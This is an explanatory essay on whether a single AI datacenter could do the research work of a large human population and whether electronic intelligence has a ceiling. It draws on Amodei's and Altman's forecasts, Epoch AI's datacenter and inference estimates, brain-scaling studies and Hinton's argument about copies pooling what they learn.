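# Can one datacenter do the research of a large human population, and does electronic intelligence have a hard ceiling?

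## The claim, and what is being compared

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expects that within a few years there will be what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": a single very capable model running as millions of copies at one site, each working faster than a person. Sam Altman, who heads the rival company OpenAI, has forecast more broadly that by the end of 2028 more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside datacenters than outside them. Until now, a country that wanted more research has had to raise, educate and pay more researchers, which takes decades. If Amodei and Altman are right, it could buy chips to do the research instead. Their forecasts also raise an older question, whether electronic intelligence can keep growing or has a hard ceiling, a level that no amount of further building, copying or redesign could pass.

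### What Amodei and Altman claim

The fullest statement of the claim is in Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), which repeats a definition from his earlier *Machines of Loving Grace*. It describes a model that is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and can work alone on a task for hours, days or weeks. The computers that trained the model can afterwards run millions of instances (running copies) of it, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on unrelated jobs or collaborate as people would. Amodei says the figure of millions matches the size of the computing clusters projected for about 2027, and he allows that the physical world or slow software may slow the instances down.

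The figure of 50 million people, which often appears in accounts of the claim, is less well supported. Later in the essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and to consider what a national security adviser should make of them. He doesn't derive the number. The headline of the Fortune article *Country of geniuses in a data center* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) turned it into a prediction about every AI cluster, which is firmer than anything Amodei wrote.

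The speed is loosely specified too. The definition gives 10 to 100 times human speed, while the passage about the 50 million describes AI systems running "hundreds of times faster" and, in the same sentence, taking ten actions for each human one. If doubling the speed is worth as much as doubling the headcount, which may not be true in research, two million instances at 10 times human speed would do as much thinking per hour as 20 million people, and five million instances at 100 times would do as much as 500 million. So 50 million is compatible with the definition, but so are numbers several times smaller or larger.

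In his January essay, Amodei wrote that such a system could be as little as one or two years away, but could also be much further off. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the country of geniuses is likely if the scaling laws hold for another year or two. The scaling laws are the observed regularity that models get predictably better as developers put more computing power into them.

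Altman made his forecast on 19 February 2026 at a summit in New Delhi. He called it "an extraordinary statement to make", added that "of course we could be wrong", and warned that centralising the technology in one company or country could lead to ruin (transcript in Digital Watch, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, 2026). He repeated the late-2028 date in Washington three weeks later (Lichtenberg, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, 2026).

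People tend to quote the two forecasts together, but only Amodei's gives enough detail to check. He describes one site and gives a number of workers and a speed, which an outsider can compare with the hardware. Altman compares the total "intellectual capacity" inside the world's datacenters with the total outside them, but he gives no unit for it, so the date could be almost anything. If the unit were words written per day, machines might pass humanity early. The date would change if the unit were theorems that mathematicians care about, or decisions that people are willing to leave to a machine. Both men also run companies that sell the product they are forecasting, which doesn't make them wrong but is a good reason to redo the calculations.

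### Models, chips and sites

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with input text. The text is split into tokens, short pieces that average about three quarters of an English word. The model uses multiplication and addition to calculate a probability for every possible next token from the tokens in view. Software picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Answers, computer programs and month-long research plans are all produced this way. Running a finished model is called inference.

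Training comes before inference and costs far more. The developer shows the model enormous amounts of text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later stages reward the model for completing tasks. The result is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model without training it again.

Amodei's step from one model to millions of instances relies on the gap between the computation needed to train a model and the computation needed to run it. Training a leading model occupies a large cluster for weeks or months while it processes trillions of tokens. The developer can then use the same chips for inference, where producing a single token takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Many instances can also share one stored set of weights, each keeping only its own text separate. The number of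 workers this amounts to is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* puts it at about 7 million for a company like OpenAI, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, counting only tasks that AI can already do.

The chips carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia calls its chips GPUs, Google builds TPUs, and Amazon builds Trainium. Analysts usually compare them by converting each into "H100 equivalents". Nvidia's H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP) per second at the precision common in AI work.

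A datacenter houses, powers and cools them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the sites through satellite images and permits, counts buildings as a single AI datacenter when they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, within 10 km), share an owner or operator, and run hardware specialised for AI. The buildings don't have to share a network, so one datacenter may not be one computer. It may also serve several companies. Epoch lists SpaceXAI, Cursor and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2, a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that SpaceXAI owns.

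Colossus 2 is also, for now, the largest AI datacenter by power capacity. Epoch AI's newer data put it at 1,246 megawatts (MW), ahead of the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, at 1,037 MW, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), in its edition of 6 November, had Colossus 2 second at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle at the same 1,037 MW. These capacities cover only the computing hardware. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50%, while actual consumption usually runs at 60 to 80% of capacity. Epoch reckons that about four in five of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, a margin wider than the gap between first and second place.

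Megawatts are a rough guide to computing power because sites use different chips. New Carlisle has a quarter more electricity than Abilene, but the equivalent of 818,000 H100s compared with Abilene's 1.02 million. Colossus 2 also leads on this measure, with the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s, or about 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second if every chip ran at full speed.

Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest datacenter has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024 the largest was Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. If the trend continues, the largest site at the start of 2028 will have the equivalent of about 5 million. Epoch expects the largest by then to be Meta's Hyperion, which is already under construction and will have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s. That is somewhat below the trend but two and a half times the computing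 power of today's largest site. Altman's forecast depends on total capacity across sites rather than on the largest one. The 99 sites that Epoch covers have a combined 15.7 gigawatts of computing capacity, and Colossus 2 accounts for about 8% of it.

### The human side of the comparison

"A nation of scientists" could mean several things, and the choice moves the target by a factor of several hundred.

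Statisticians count researchers in full-time equivalents. They divide the hours people spend on research and development by the hours of a conventional full-time job, so a lecturer who spends two days of a five-day week on research adds 0.4 to the total (Our World in Data, *Researchers in R&D per million people*, 2025). The count includes historians, economists and engineers who develop products, as well as laboratory scientists. It excludes technicians and support staff, whom OECD (2026) counts only in the wider class of R&D personnel. The narrower count is fairer for a comparison with software, since Amodei's geniuses have no bodies and would need a person or a robot to do technicians' work.

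UNESCO collects national surveys of researchers, and its 2021 *Science Report* gives a world total of about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers for 2018, including about 1.9 million in China. The true figures are certainly higher by now, but these are good enough for a comparison in which the AI side is uncertain by a factor of hundreds. The smallest group in the comparison is the staff of the frontier AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable models. Their number changes from month to month, and ten thousand is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

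| Group | Approximate size | What the number counts |
|---|---|---|
| Staff of the frontier AI companies | 10,000 | people, order of magnitude only |
| Researchers in China | 1.9 million | full-time equivalents, 2018 |
| Researchers in the world | 8.9 million | full-time equivalents, 2018 |
| Amodei's imagined country | 50 million | people, in a thought experiment |

Compared with the other rows, the word "country" seems to understate the claim. No country has 50 million researchers, and the whole world had less than a fifth of that number. If one site did the work of Amodei's 50 million geniuses, its output would be several times that of all organised human research, even if each genius did no more than an average human researcher.

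The smallest number in the table matters at least as much as the largest. An AI company that added the equivalent of 10,000 competent AI researchers to its staff would roughly double the workforce at the frontier of its field, using only a small fraction of the capacity in Epoch's estimate. So the claim could be badly wrong about science in general and still hold for the one field where the AI companies do their own research. But Epoch's 7 million workers can't be assumed to be equivalent to competent AI researchers, because the estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. A full-time-equivalent researcher in UNESCO's tables does the whole job, including whatever parts of it a model can't do yet.

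### Matching a population, and hitting a ceiling

Whether one datacenter can match the research output of a large population is an empirical question about the near future. The answer depends on how many AI instances the datacenter can run, how good each one is, how much more research gets done as researchers are added, and the supply of the other things research needs, such as laboratories, patients and time. Whether electronic intelligence has a hard ceiling is a separate question. Even if it has none, a datacenter could fail to match a small university because it has no laboratories. If there is a ceiling, it could be so far above human level that a datacenter would outdo every living scientist long before reaching it.

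"Ceiling" is itself ambiguous, and a good deal of argument on the subject slides between three meanings.

A ceiling on computation is the most operations that a machine can perform per second, per joule of energy or per kilogram of matter. Physics sets such limits, so engineers can calculate how far today's chips fall short of them. These limits don't determine how much a mind can achieve with the operations it has. A better algorithm can get the same answer with a thousandth of the work, so evidence that chips are nearing their physical limits doesn't show that AI is nearing a limit too. Nor does room for more computing show that AI can achieve much more, since a billion times more computing might lead to very few additional discoveries.

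A performance ceiling is specific to a task. In noughts and crosses, correct play never loses, so a child who has learned the strategy plays as well against a perfect opponent as any superintelligence could. Chess must have a ceiling too, although nobody knows how close the best programs are to it. A model that scores 100% on a test has reached the ceiling of that test, but a harder one may separate it from its rivals again. Many important tasks, such as designing a cheaper battery or curing a disease, have no known top score, and a system with perfect marks on every existing test may still have much room to improve at them.

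The remaining meaning concerns how much any mind, however fast, can learn from the evidence it has. If somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 100 times and gets 50 heads, the natural estimate of the chance of heads is one half, with a typical error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or five percentage points. Without other information about the coin, neither thinking harder about those 100 flips nor having a million instances study them will reduce the error. Halving it requires 300 more flips, and faster thinking does not speed those up.

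## What limits human brains, and what copying changes

A society can get more thinking done with better brains or more of them, but biology makes both slow. Amodei's claim depends on software avoiding these biological limits. It clearly avoids some, such as skull size, but it is much less clear whether it avoids the need for each worker to learn a job separately.

### Why a bigger brain is hard to build

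The human brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, and a resting adult burns roughly 100 watts. Michel Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) gives 15 watts, while *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, 1995) gives 50. All three figures are far below the 700 watts a single H100 chip can draw. But the brain's energy has to come from food, and a newborn's brain takes 65% of the body's supply. About four fifths of the energy used in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, goes on communication, so a brain with more wiring needs more food.

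Karbowski (2009), in *Thermodynamic constraints on neural dimensions, firing rates, brain temperature and size*, calculated that heat doesn't limit brain size. His model estimates how much heat is produced by the molecular pumps that push sodium back out of nerve cells, and how much of it the blood and scalp remove. A larger brain has less surface for each unit of volume, but this matters little because blood cools the brain from the inside. In every mammal he modelled except the mouse, deep brain tissue was only 0.1 to 0.2°C warmer than the blood, and a difference of about 5°C would be tolerable. His heat estimate could be off by up to 30%, but the margin is far wider than that. Mouse and elephant brains have similar thermal properties even though they differ in size by a factor of 10,000. Karbowski concludes that brains could be heavier than 5 kg, the largest he knew of.

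Cochrane and colleagues also found that heat alone would not limit a human-type brain until it had ten times its present diameter, or a thousand times its volume. (Hofman, citing them, writes ten times the "size", which could be misread as volume.) Blood vessels would become a problem sooner. They fill about a fourteenth of the brain now, and in this model their share doubles each time the radius doubles, so at eight times the present radius they would take up about half the space.

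Distance is harder to deal with. Nerve cells signal along thin fibres called axons. According to Cochrane and colleagues, the insulated axons of the white matter, which connect distant regions, carry signals at about 10 metres per second, and the bare axons of the grey matter at about 1. Crossing a 10 cm brain therefore takes 10 to 20 milliseconds, and a wider brain would take longer unless its axons were faster. Thicker axons are faster, but in bare ones the speed rises only with the square root of the diameter, so doubling it takes four times the diameter and sixteen times the volume. Insulation makes an axon of the same diameter about ten times faster, but mammals already have it.

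Brains could save space by packing thinner axons closer together, but noise limits how thin an axon can be. An axon fires when ion channels, tiny protein valves in its membrane, open and let charged atoms through. Random thermal motion sometimes opens one by accident. In a thick axon the other channels offset this, but a very thin axon has so few that one accidental opening can set off a false signal. The Cambridge neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at 150 to 200 nanometres, and that the thinnest in the cortex are already close to this. Karbowski's thermal limit is at most 26 nanometres, so noise stops axons from shrinking long before heat does.

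Wiring also takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Connecting each of U units directly to every other takes U × (U − 1) connections, so 1,000 units need 999,000 and 2,000 need almost four million. Brains avoid needing so many by connecting mostly nearby cells, but white matter still takes up 9% of the brain in the pygmy marmoset and about 35% in humans.

### Hofman's peak at 3,500 cubic centimetres

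Hofman used this trend to estimate how large a primate brain could usefully become. Among monkeys, apes and humans, the volume of the brain's grey matter grows almost in proportion to brain volume V (as V<sup>0.985</sup>), while its white matter grows faster (as V<sup>1.241</sup>). He extended both curves to brains larger than any primate has had and subtracted them from the total:

S = V − aV<sup>0.985</sup> − bV<sup>1.241</sup>

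The constants a and b come from the fit, and S is the volume left for everything outside the cortex, such as the brainstem and the cerebellum. S rises to a maximum of 366 cubic centimetres (cm³) when the whole brain reaches 3,575 cm³. In larger brains S shrinks, and at about 8,750 cm³ the brain would be all cortex. In modern humans, whose brains are about 1,400 cm³, S is roughly two thirds of its maximum.

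Hofman concludes that processing power peaks near 3,500 cm³ and that humans are about two thirds of the way there. But his curve shows only S, which is a volume of tissue. To get from S to processing power, he assumes that a brain integrates information less well once the regions outside the cortex start to shrink, even though the cortex keeps growing. That may be right, but he has no measurements of it. He also assumes that the brain's design stays constant, though he allows that new or more specialised structures could evolve. The curve also extends to brains two and a half times the size of the largest in the data.

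Other calculations put the best size in the same region. Hofman reports an earlier model by Prothero and Sundsten, based on the area through which nerve fibres can pass in and out of the cortical folds, with a maximum at 2,800 cm³. By his summary, Cochrane and colleagues put the optimum at about twice the present volume, with today's brain performing 20 to 30% below the maximum. These models all assume a fixed design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If they are roughly right, the possible gain is small. A brain at two thirds of its maximum could improve by half, and one that is 20 to 30% below could improve by 25 to 43%. The brain would have to more than double in size to achieve this, while an employer can get the same gain by hiring one more person for every two already employed.

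Brain scans support the wiring part of the argument. In *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*, Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues (2021) compared 14 primate species. They divided the cortex into 50 regions per hemisphere and traced the fibres between them from the diffusion of water in the tissue. In the Senegal galago, a small primate whose cerebrum (the brain without cerebellum and brainstem) measures 2.6 cm³, fibres linked 52% of the possible pairs of regions. In the great apes, including humans, the share was 31 to 37%. Short connections, spanning less than a fifth of the brain's length, made up 36% of all connections in the galago and 60% in humans, so long connections were a smaller share in humans. The corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres, was also smaller relative to the cortex in humans, with one square centimetre for every 211 of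 cortex, compared with one for every 90 in the galago.

*The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues, 2014) found a similar pattern in 138 people. Larger brains had stronger connections within each hemisphere, but the connections between hemispheres were only marginally stronger. Both studies rely on diffusion scans, which miss some real fibres and report others that don't exist. Ardesch and colleagues had only one animal for several of their species, including the galago. They also cite a study by Assaf and colleagues which suggests that overall connectivity stays about the same across mammals.

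Intelligence needn't fall even if connectedness does. Humans are among the least connected of the 14 species, yet they are the cleverest. Larger brains seem to compensate by specialising, with each hemisphere doing more of its work alone. Laughlin expects further growth to bring diminishing returns rather than hit a hard limit, which fits the evidence better than a precise peak does.

The remaining possible limit is birth, because a baby's head has to pass through the pelvis of a mother who walks upright. Hofman doubts that this firmly limits brain size, since brains can do much of their growing after birth. But primates with larger brains mature later and have longer generations. Humans may therefore be able to evolve larger brains, but only with a longer childhood, and childhood is already one of the main reasons it takes so long to produce a researcher.

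### Why people can't copy what they know

Human brains are more or less stuck at their present size, so humanity has added thinking power mainly by adding people. Each person starts without language or arithmetic and spends two decades or more learning, mostly things that other people already knew. A retiring surgeon can pass on her skill only by teaching a successor, who then has to practise for years.

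Teaching is slow partly because people exchange information slowly. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that a person's throughput is about 10 bits per second, although the senses gather around a billion. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For example, a very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister find rates of the same order of magnitude in speaking, reading, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube.

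The figure for the senses comes from the eye. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* retraces the calculation, in which each of the eye's 6 million cone cells puts out about 270 bits per second, for a total of 1.6 billion. Estimates for narrower functions are tiny by comparison, though they differ from each other by a factor of up to about 30. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimate 3 to 4 bits per second for the control of attention and choice. *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness.

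The 10-bit estimate leaves out most of what the brain does, such as adjusting dozens of muscles several times a second as someone walks down a rocky path without thinking about it. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, the measure counts only what changes the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key a little harder doesn't. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of how much computing a brain does, for which there are separate, very uncertain estimates in FLOP/s. It is a better guide to how fast one person can deliberately tell another something.

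The value of a message depends on what the listener already knows. "Try it without the catalyst" carries perhaps 30 bits and could save a chemist a year, but only if the chemist has been working on the same reaction. Experts who share a background can learn a lot from each other at 10 bits per second, but a beginner, who most needs the knowledge, learns much less at that rate.

Someone who took in 10 bits per second without a pause for 80 years would receive only about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> bits, or three gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A direct connection between brain and computer might not help much. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly: The Paradoxical Slowness of Human Behavior* reports that, on the new estimate, a brain would still communicate through such an interface at 10 bits per second.

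### Training once and copying the result

A language model also learns slowly at the start, and far more slowly than a child if measured by the amount of text it needs. A person who read at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would get through about 7 billion words in 80 years. Developers train models on trillions of tokens, and one trillion is more than a hundred such lifetimes of reading. Amodei concedes that this is a puzzle. He suggests that training lies somewhere between a person's learning and the evolution that shaped the brain, because a model starts from random numbers and a baby doesn't. But a developer has to go through this inefficient training only once per model, whereas every person has to be educated separately.

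Once a model is trained, its developer copies the weights. A trillion weights stored at 8 bits each make a one-terabyte file, which a 100-gigabit-per-second network link can move in 80 seconds. At the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for people, the transfer would take about 25,000 years. That comparison is unfair to people, because Zheng and Meister count only information that the receiver couldn't have predicted, and a file of weights surely contains a lot of redundancy. If 99.9% of it were redundant, the transfer would still take 25 years, about as long as it takes to educate a scientist.

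Every instance started from the copied weights immediately has the full skill of the original. It also has the original's blind spots, which matters a good deal for research. Instances differ in their context, which is the text each has received and produced so far, and in the intermediate results that the chips have calculated from that text.

Software can save all of this to storage, give the chips to another job, and restore the instance a week later at the exact word where it stopped. It can also start several copies from the same saved state. A laboratory might let an instance spend a day reading about a problem, then start ten copies from that evening's state and have each try a different approach. No human team can do this, because people can't be copied.

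Copying also changes hiring. In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, pointed out that an employer who hires a person risks choosing badly, while one who has tested a model can simply run more copies of it. He argued to Amodei that if AI workers are so much easier to hire than people, slow adoption by companies can't fully explain why AI isn't yet doing more of the world's work. Part of the reason, in his view, must be that the models still lack an ability, which he took to be learning on the job. Amodei replied that legal review, security checks and retraining staff take time however good the product is. Slow adoption and the missing ability could both be part of the explanation.

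### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three ways a system could greatly exceed human minds. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. His example is a copy of a human brain that runs 10,000 times faster than the original and could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds, organised so well that together they far outperform any existing group or system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, and can have thoughts that no human would reach.

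Amodei's country of geniuses has some of each of Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence. Its numbers make it collective, its pace is a modest version of speed, and the comparison with Nobel laureates is a claim about quality, though a much weaker one than Bostrom's. Copying provides only the numbers, while speed comes from chips and software, and quality from better training. A million copies of a mediocre chemist may be excellent at screening compounds and still never have the idea that was needed.

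Axons and synapses limit how fast people think. Language carries only 10 bits per second, so it connects the people in a group much less tightly than axons connect the parts of a brain. Hofman's peak, if it exists, limits the quality of human thinking. Bostrom thinks any one of his three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could eventually build the others, since a fast or numerous research force could work on designing better minds. That is plausible over a long enough period, but it doesn't imply that one datacenter running copies of a present-day model would do it quickly.

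### Hinton's argument that copies can pool what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks copying matters even more for learning than for headcount. He began making this argument widely in 2023. Identical models can each learn from different data and then share the changes to their weights, so every copy gains what any of them has learned. He compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

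Developers already do this whenever they train a large model. They load the same weights, w, onto many groups of chips and give each group a different batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, which is a list with one number per weight showing how the error on its batch would change if that weight went up slightly. The groups then send each other their gradients, take the average, and all make the same small adjustment:

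w<sub>new</sub> = w − η × (g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>N</sub>) / N

Here g<sub>1</sub> to g<sub>N</sub> are the gradients from the N groups and η is the step size, a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose a single weight has the value 2.0. One copy's batch gives it a gradient of 0.6, and another's gives −0.2. The average is 0.2, so with a step size of 0.5 both copies move the weight to 1.9. Each copy has now learned from text that only the other processed. Because the gradient of an average error equals the average of the gradients, N copies with equal batches end up with the same weights, apart from rounding, as one copy that processed all the batches together before adjusting its weights.

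People can't share knowledge by copying synapse strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring. A synapse that changes in a teacher's brain has no exact match in the pupil's. Hinton calls the brain's kind of computing "mortal" because the knowledge depends on one particular piece of hardware and is lost with it. To pass it on, the teacher has to produce sentences, and the pupil has to adjust his own brain until he could have produced them too. A 20-word sentence has about 100 letters and carries on the order of 100 bits, while one round of gradient sharing between copies of a model can involve a trillion numbers.

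The method requires all the copies to start each step with the same weights. The further copies diverge, the more they resemble separate brains. If two copies train separately for months, the same weight may come to play a different role in each, and averaging them can produce a model worse than either. Copies with a common starting point often merge well if they haven't diverged far, and engineers can let them take a fair number of steps between exchanges.

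### What deployed instances keep

Hinton's argument applies to training, but Amodei's millions of workers would be running after training. By default, a deployed instance doesn't compute gradients or change its weights. It may spend a week discovering that a laboratory's measurements are unreliable on humid days, but that discovery is lost when the job ends and the software discards the context, unless the instance wrote it down. A thousand other instances may be making the same discovery at the same time. In this respect, a million deployed copies are at a disadvantage to a million human employees, who can remember what they learned on earlier jobs.

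Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, meaning that a model keeps learning from its work after training. One way to provide it is to keep training each instance on its own experience. But instances trained separately could no longer share all their weights. Each would have to store at least its own changes, which would make copies more expensive. New training also tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In addition, a week of office work rarely provides a clear score from which to calculate the model's error.

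Where customers allow it, developers can instead collect records of what instances did and train the next version on them. This is a slower form of Hinton's pooling, since every future instance benefits, but only after the next release. A model built for everyone is also unlikely to retain a detail that matters to one laboratory.

Patel used his video editors to illustrate what language models lack. Over about six months, the editors become much more useful as they learn what he and his audience like. He thinks a language model does "a seven-out-of-ten job" on a task such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but he can't keep helping it improve as he would an employee. So he still hires people for work that is purely text in and text out. He is sceptical that AI will change the world enormously unless it can learn on the job in this way.

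Amodei answered that learning on the job may not be necessary. His first reason is that a trained model already has more knowledge of most subjects than any new employee, so it has less to learn. His second is that models learn within their context. A model given a set of examples picks up the pattern, which Amodei describes as like human on-the-job learning, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He thinks these abilities "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, but he doesn't know for sure and says there may be gaps. As evidence, he said that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that its coding model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because the model can read the whole codebase at the start of a task.

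Patel replied that programming is unusual because a codebase records most of what a newcomer needs to know. This seems the stronger point for research. A model can read most of mathematics, but experimental biologists depend on things nobody has written down, such as which freezer is unreliable and what a healthy cell culture looks like.

Amodei said that a million tokens of context can amount to days of human learning, which is about right. A million tokens are about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Six months of full-time work is around 1,000 hours, so by the same crude measure an instance would need a context length of about 20 million tokens to match Patel's experienced editor. Patel objected that context lengths had stayed in roughly the same range for two years after reaching 128,000 tokens, and that users report worse answers when the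 context gets very long. Amodei considers both to be engineering problems. He suggested that models deteriorate when developers train them on short contexts and then serve them with long ones. Long contexts also use a lot of memory, because the chips must store intermediate results for every token. An operator with a fixed number of chips may therefore have to choose between running more instances and giving each one a longer context.

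If long contexts do work, copying becomes valuable again. An operator could let one instance spend the equivalent of six months learning about a company, save its state, and start a thousand copies with that experience, which is a large advantage over people. But if a thousand instances have each had different experiences, the operator can't average their contexts as developers average gradients. The instances would have to write reports and read each other's, much as human colleagues do, although they can read far faster than people.

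In the same interview Amodei said that Anthropic was working on continual learning and that there was "a good chance" of solving it within a year or two. That period ends between early 2027 and early 2028, so in late 2026 it is too early to judge his forecast. For now the usual substitutes are longer contexts, written notes and a new version of the model every few months. These may be enough for an AI company's own research, which is mostly code and logged experiments, but are least likely to be enough in a laboratory where much of the knowledge has never been written down.

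## How many digital workers one datacenter can run, and how fast

An operator chooses how many instances to run, how long their contexts are, how fast each instance runs and how large a model to use, and more of any of these leaves less capacity for the others. The number of digital workers a site can run therefore depends on these choices as well as on the site's size. Context length alone can change that number by a factor of 40.

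### Reading, writing and fetching

The chips first process all of a request's input tokens together, a stage called prefill. They save intermediate results for each token in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values"), so they don't have to process the same text again. Then they generate the output one token at a time, and can't start on a token until they have the one before it.

A model with N active weights needs about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each weight. Moving the weights from the chip's memory to its arithmetic units takes much longer than the arithmetic, because the chip has to fetch every active weight again for each token it generates.

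Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the time per token on a single chip, for short contexts, as the longer of two times:

time per token = max(size of the weights / memory bandwidth, 2N × b / FLOP/s)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch per second, and b is the batch size, the number of users it serves at once. Suppose an H100 runs Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, at one byte per weight. The chip can fetch 3.3 terabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. A single user gets 47 tokens per second, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. If 300 users share the chip, each fetch serves all of them, so each user still gets 47 tokens per second and the chip produces about 14,000 in total. With more than 300 users,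 the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching, so adding users slows everyone down without increasing the total.

Batching makes running many instances more efficient, but it doesn't reduce the work of handling context. Each user has a separate KV cache, which the chip must fetch again for every new token. Long inputs also take disproportionately long to read, because the model compares each token with all the tokens before it. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

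### What one rack can write

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this reasoning to Nvidia's GB200 rack, which contains 72 closely linked chips. Its example model is Kimi K2.6, the most capable open model on Epoch's index in May 2026. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them for each token.

Suppose each user sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack can fetch 576 terabytes per second, so it can fetch all the weights in 0.87 milliseconds. With many users in the batch, it has to fetch nearly all of them each time it writes one token per user, because different tokens use different weights. Writing 1,000 tokens for each user therefore takes 868 milliseconds of fetching weights, however many users share the rack, plus half a millisecond per user for fetching the caches. The arithmetic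 takes about 1.5 milliseconds per user, two thirds of it for processing the input.

The rack can read one user's input while it fetches weights for another's output, so its speed depends only on which task takes longer in total. The two times are equal at about 870 users. With that many users or more, the rack writes 1,000 tokens every 1.5 milliseconds, or nearly 670,000 per second.

Epoch also accounts for speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The output is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone. This triples writing speed when fetching is the bottleneck but does not speed up reading, so the overall speedup is at most 1.6 to 2 times.

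With these refinements, Epoch's theoretical figure is a little over 600,000 tokens per second, but real systems are slower. Epoch fitted its formulas to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design, and found that the chips achieved 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, and lost a further 5 milliseconds at each step. This lowers the estimate to 400,000 tokens per second for a rack. The largest measured run used far less than a full rack, so this figure is partly an extrapolation.

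By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold about 48,000 racks of this type, counting both the GB200 and the newer GB300. Epoch estimates that together they could generate 20 billion tokens per second if each request had 8,000 tokens of input, 6 billion if it had 25,000, and 0.5 billion if it had 128,000. The longest input is 16 times as long as the shortest but cuts the output by a factor of 40.

### A one-gigawatt site

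OpenAI's site in Abilene shows how many chips a gigawatt can support. Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed that each building has 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists eight buildings with 103 megawatts of computing hardware each, so each chip and its share of the surrounding equipment needs 2.06 kilowatts. Cooling and other overheads raise this to about 2.5 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt site can therefore power about 400,000 chips, or 5,500 racks, which is almost exactly what Abilene has.

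To turn tokens into workers, Epoch used results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday would then take 0.8 to 8 million tokens. If all 400,000 chips served a model like Kimi K2.6 around the clock, the site could run:

| Input per request | Tokens written per second | Tokens written per day | Digital workers |
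|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.3 billion | 200 trillion | 25 to 250 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 690 million | 60 trillion | 7 to 75 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 58 million | 5 trillion | 0.6 to 6 million |

Even the workforce in the bottom row is large, ranging from a third of China's researchers to two thirds of the world's, though only for tasks the model can do.

These workers would also be cheap. Epoch AI puts the full cost of a large site, including the chips, at $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing hardware. Abilene's 824 megawatts would therefore cost about $7 billion a year, or between $1,100 and $11,000 for each worker in the bottom row, who would work every day of the year.

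The top row is unrealistic for research because 8,000 tokens is the length of a chat or a short document. Coding requests average around 25,000 input tokens, and a long coding session can reach several hundred thousand.

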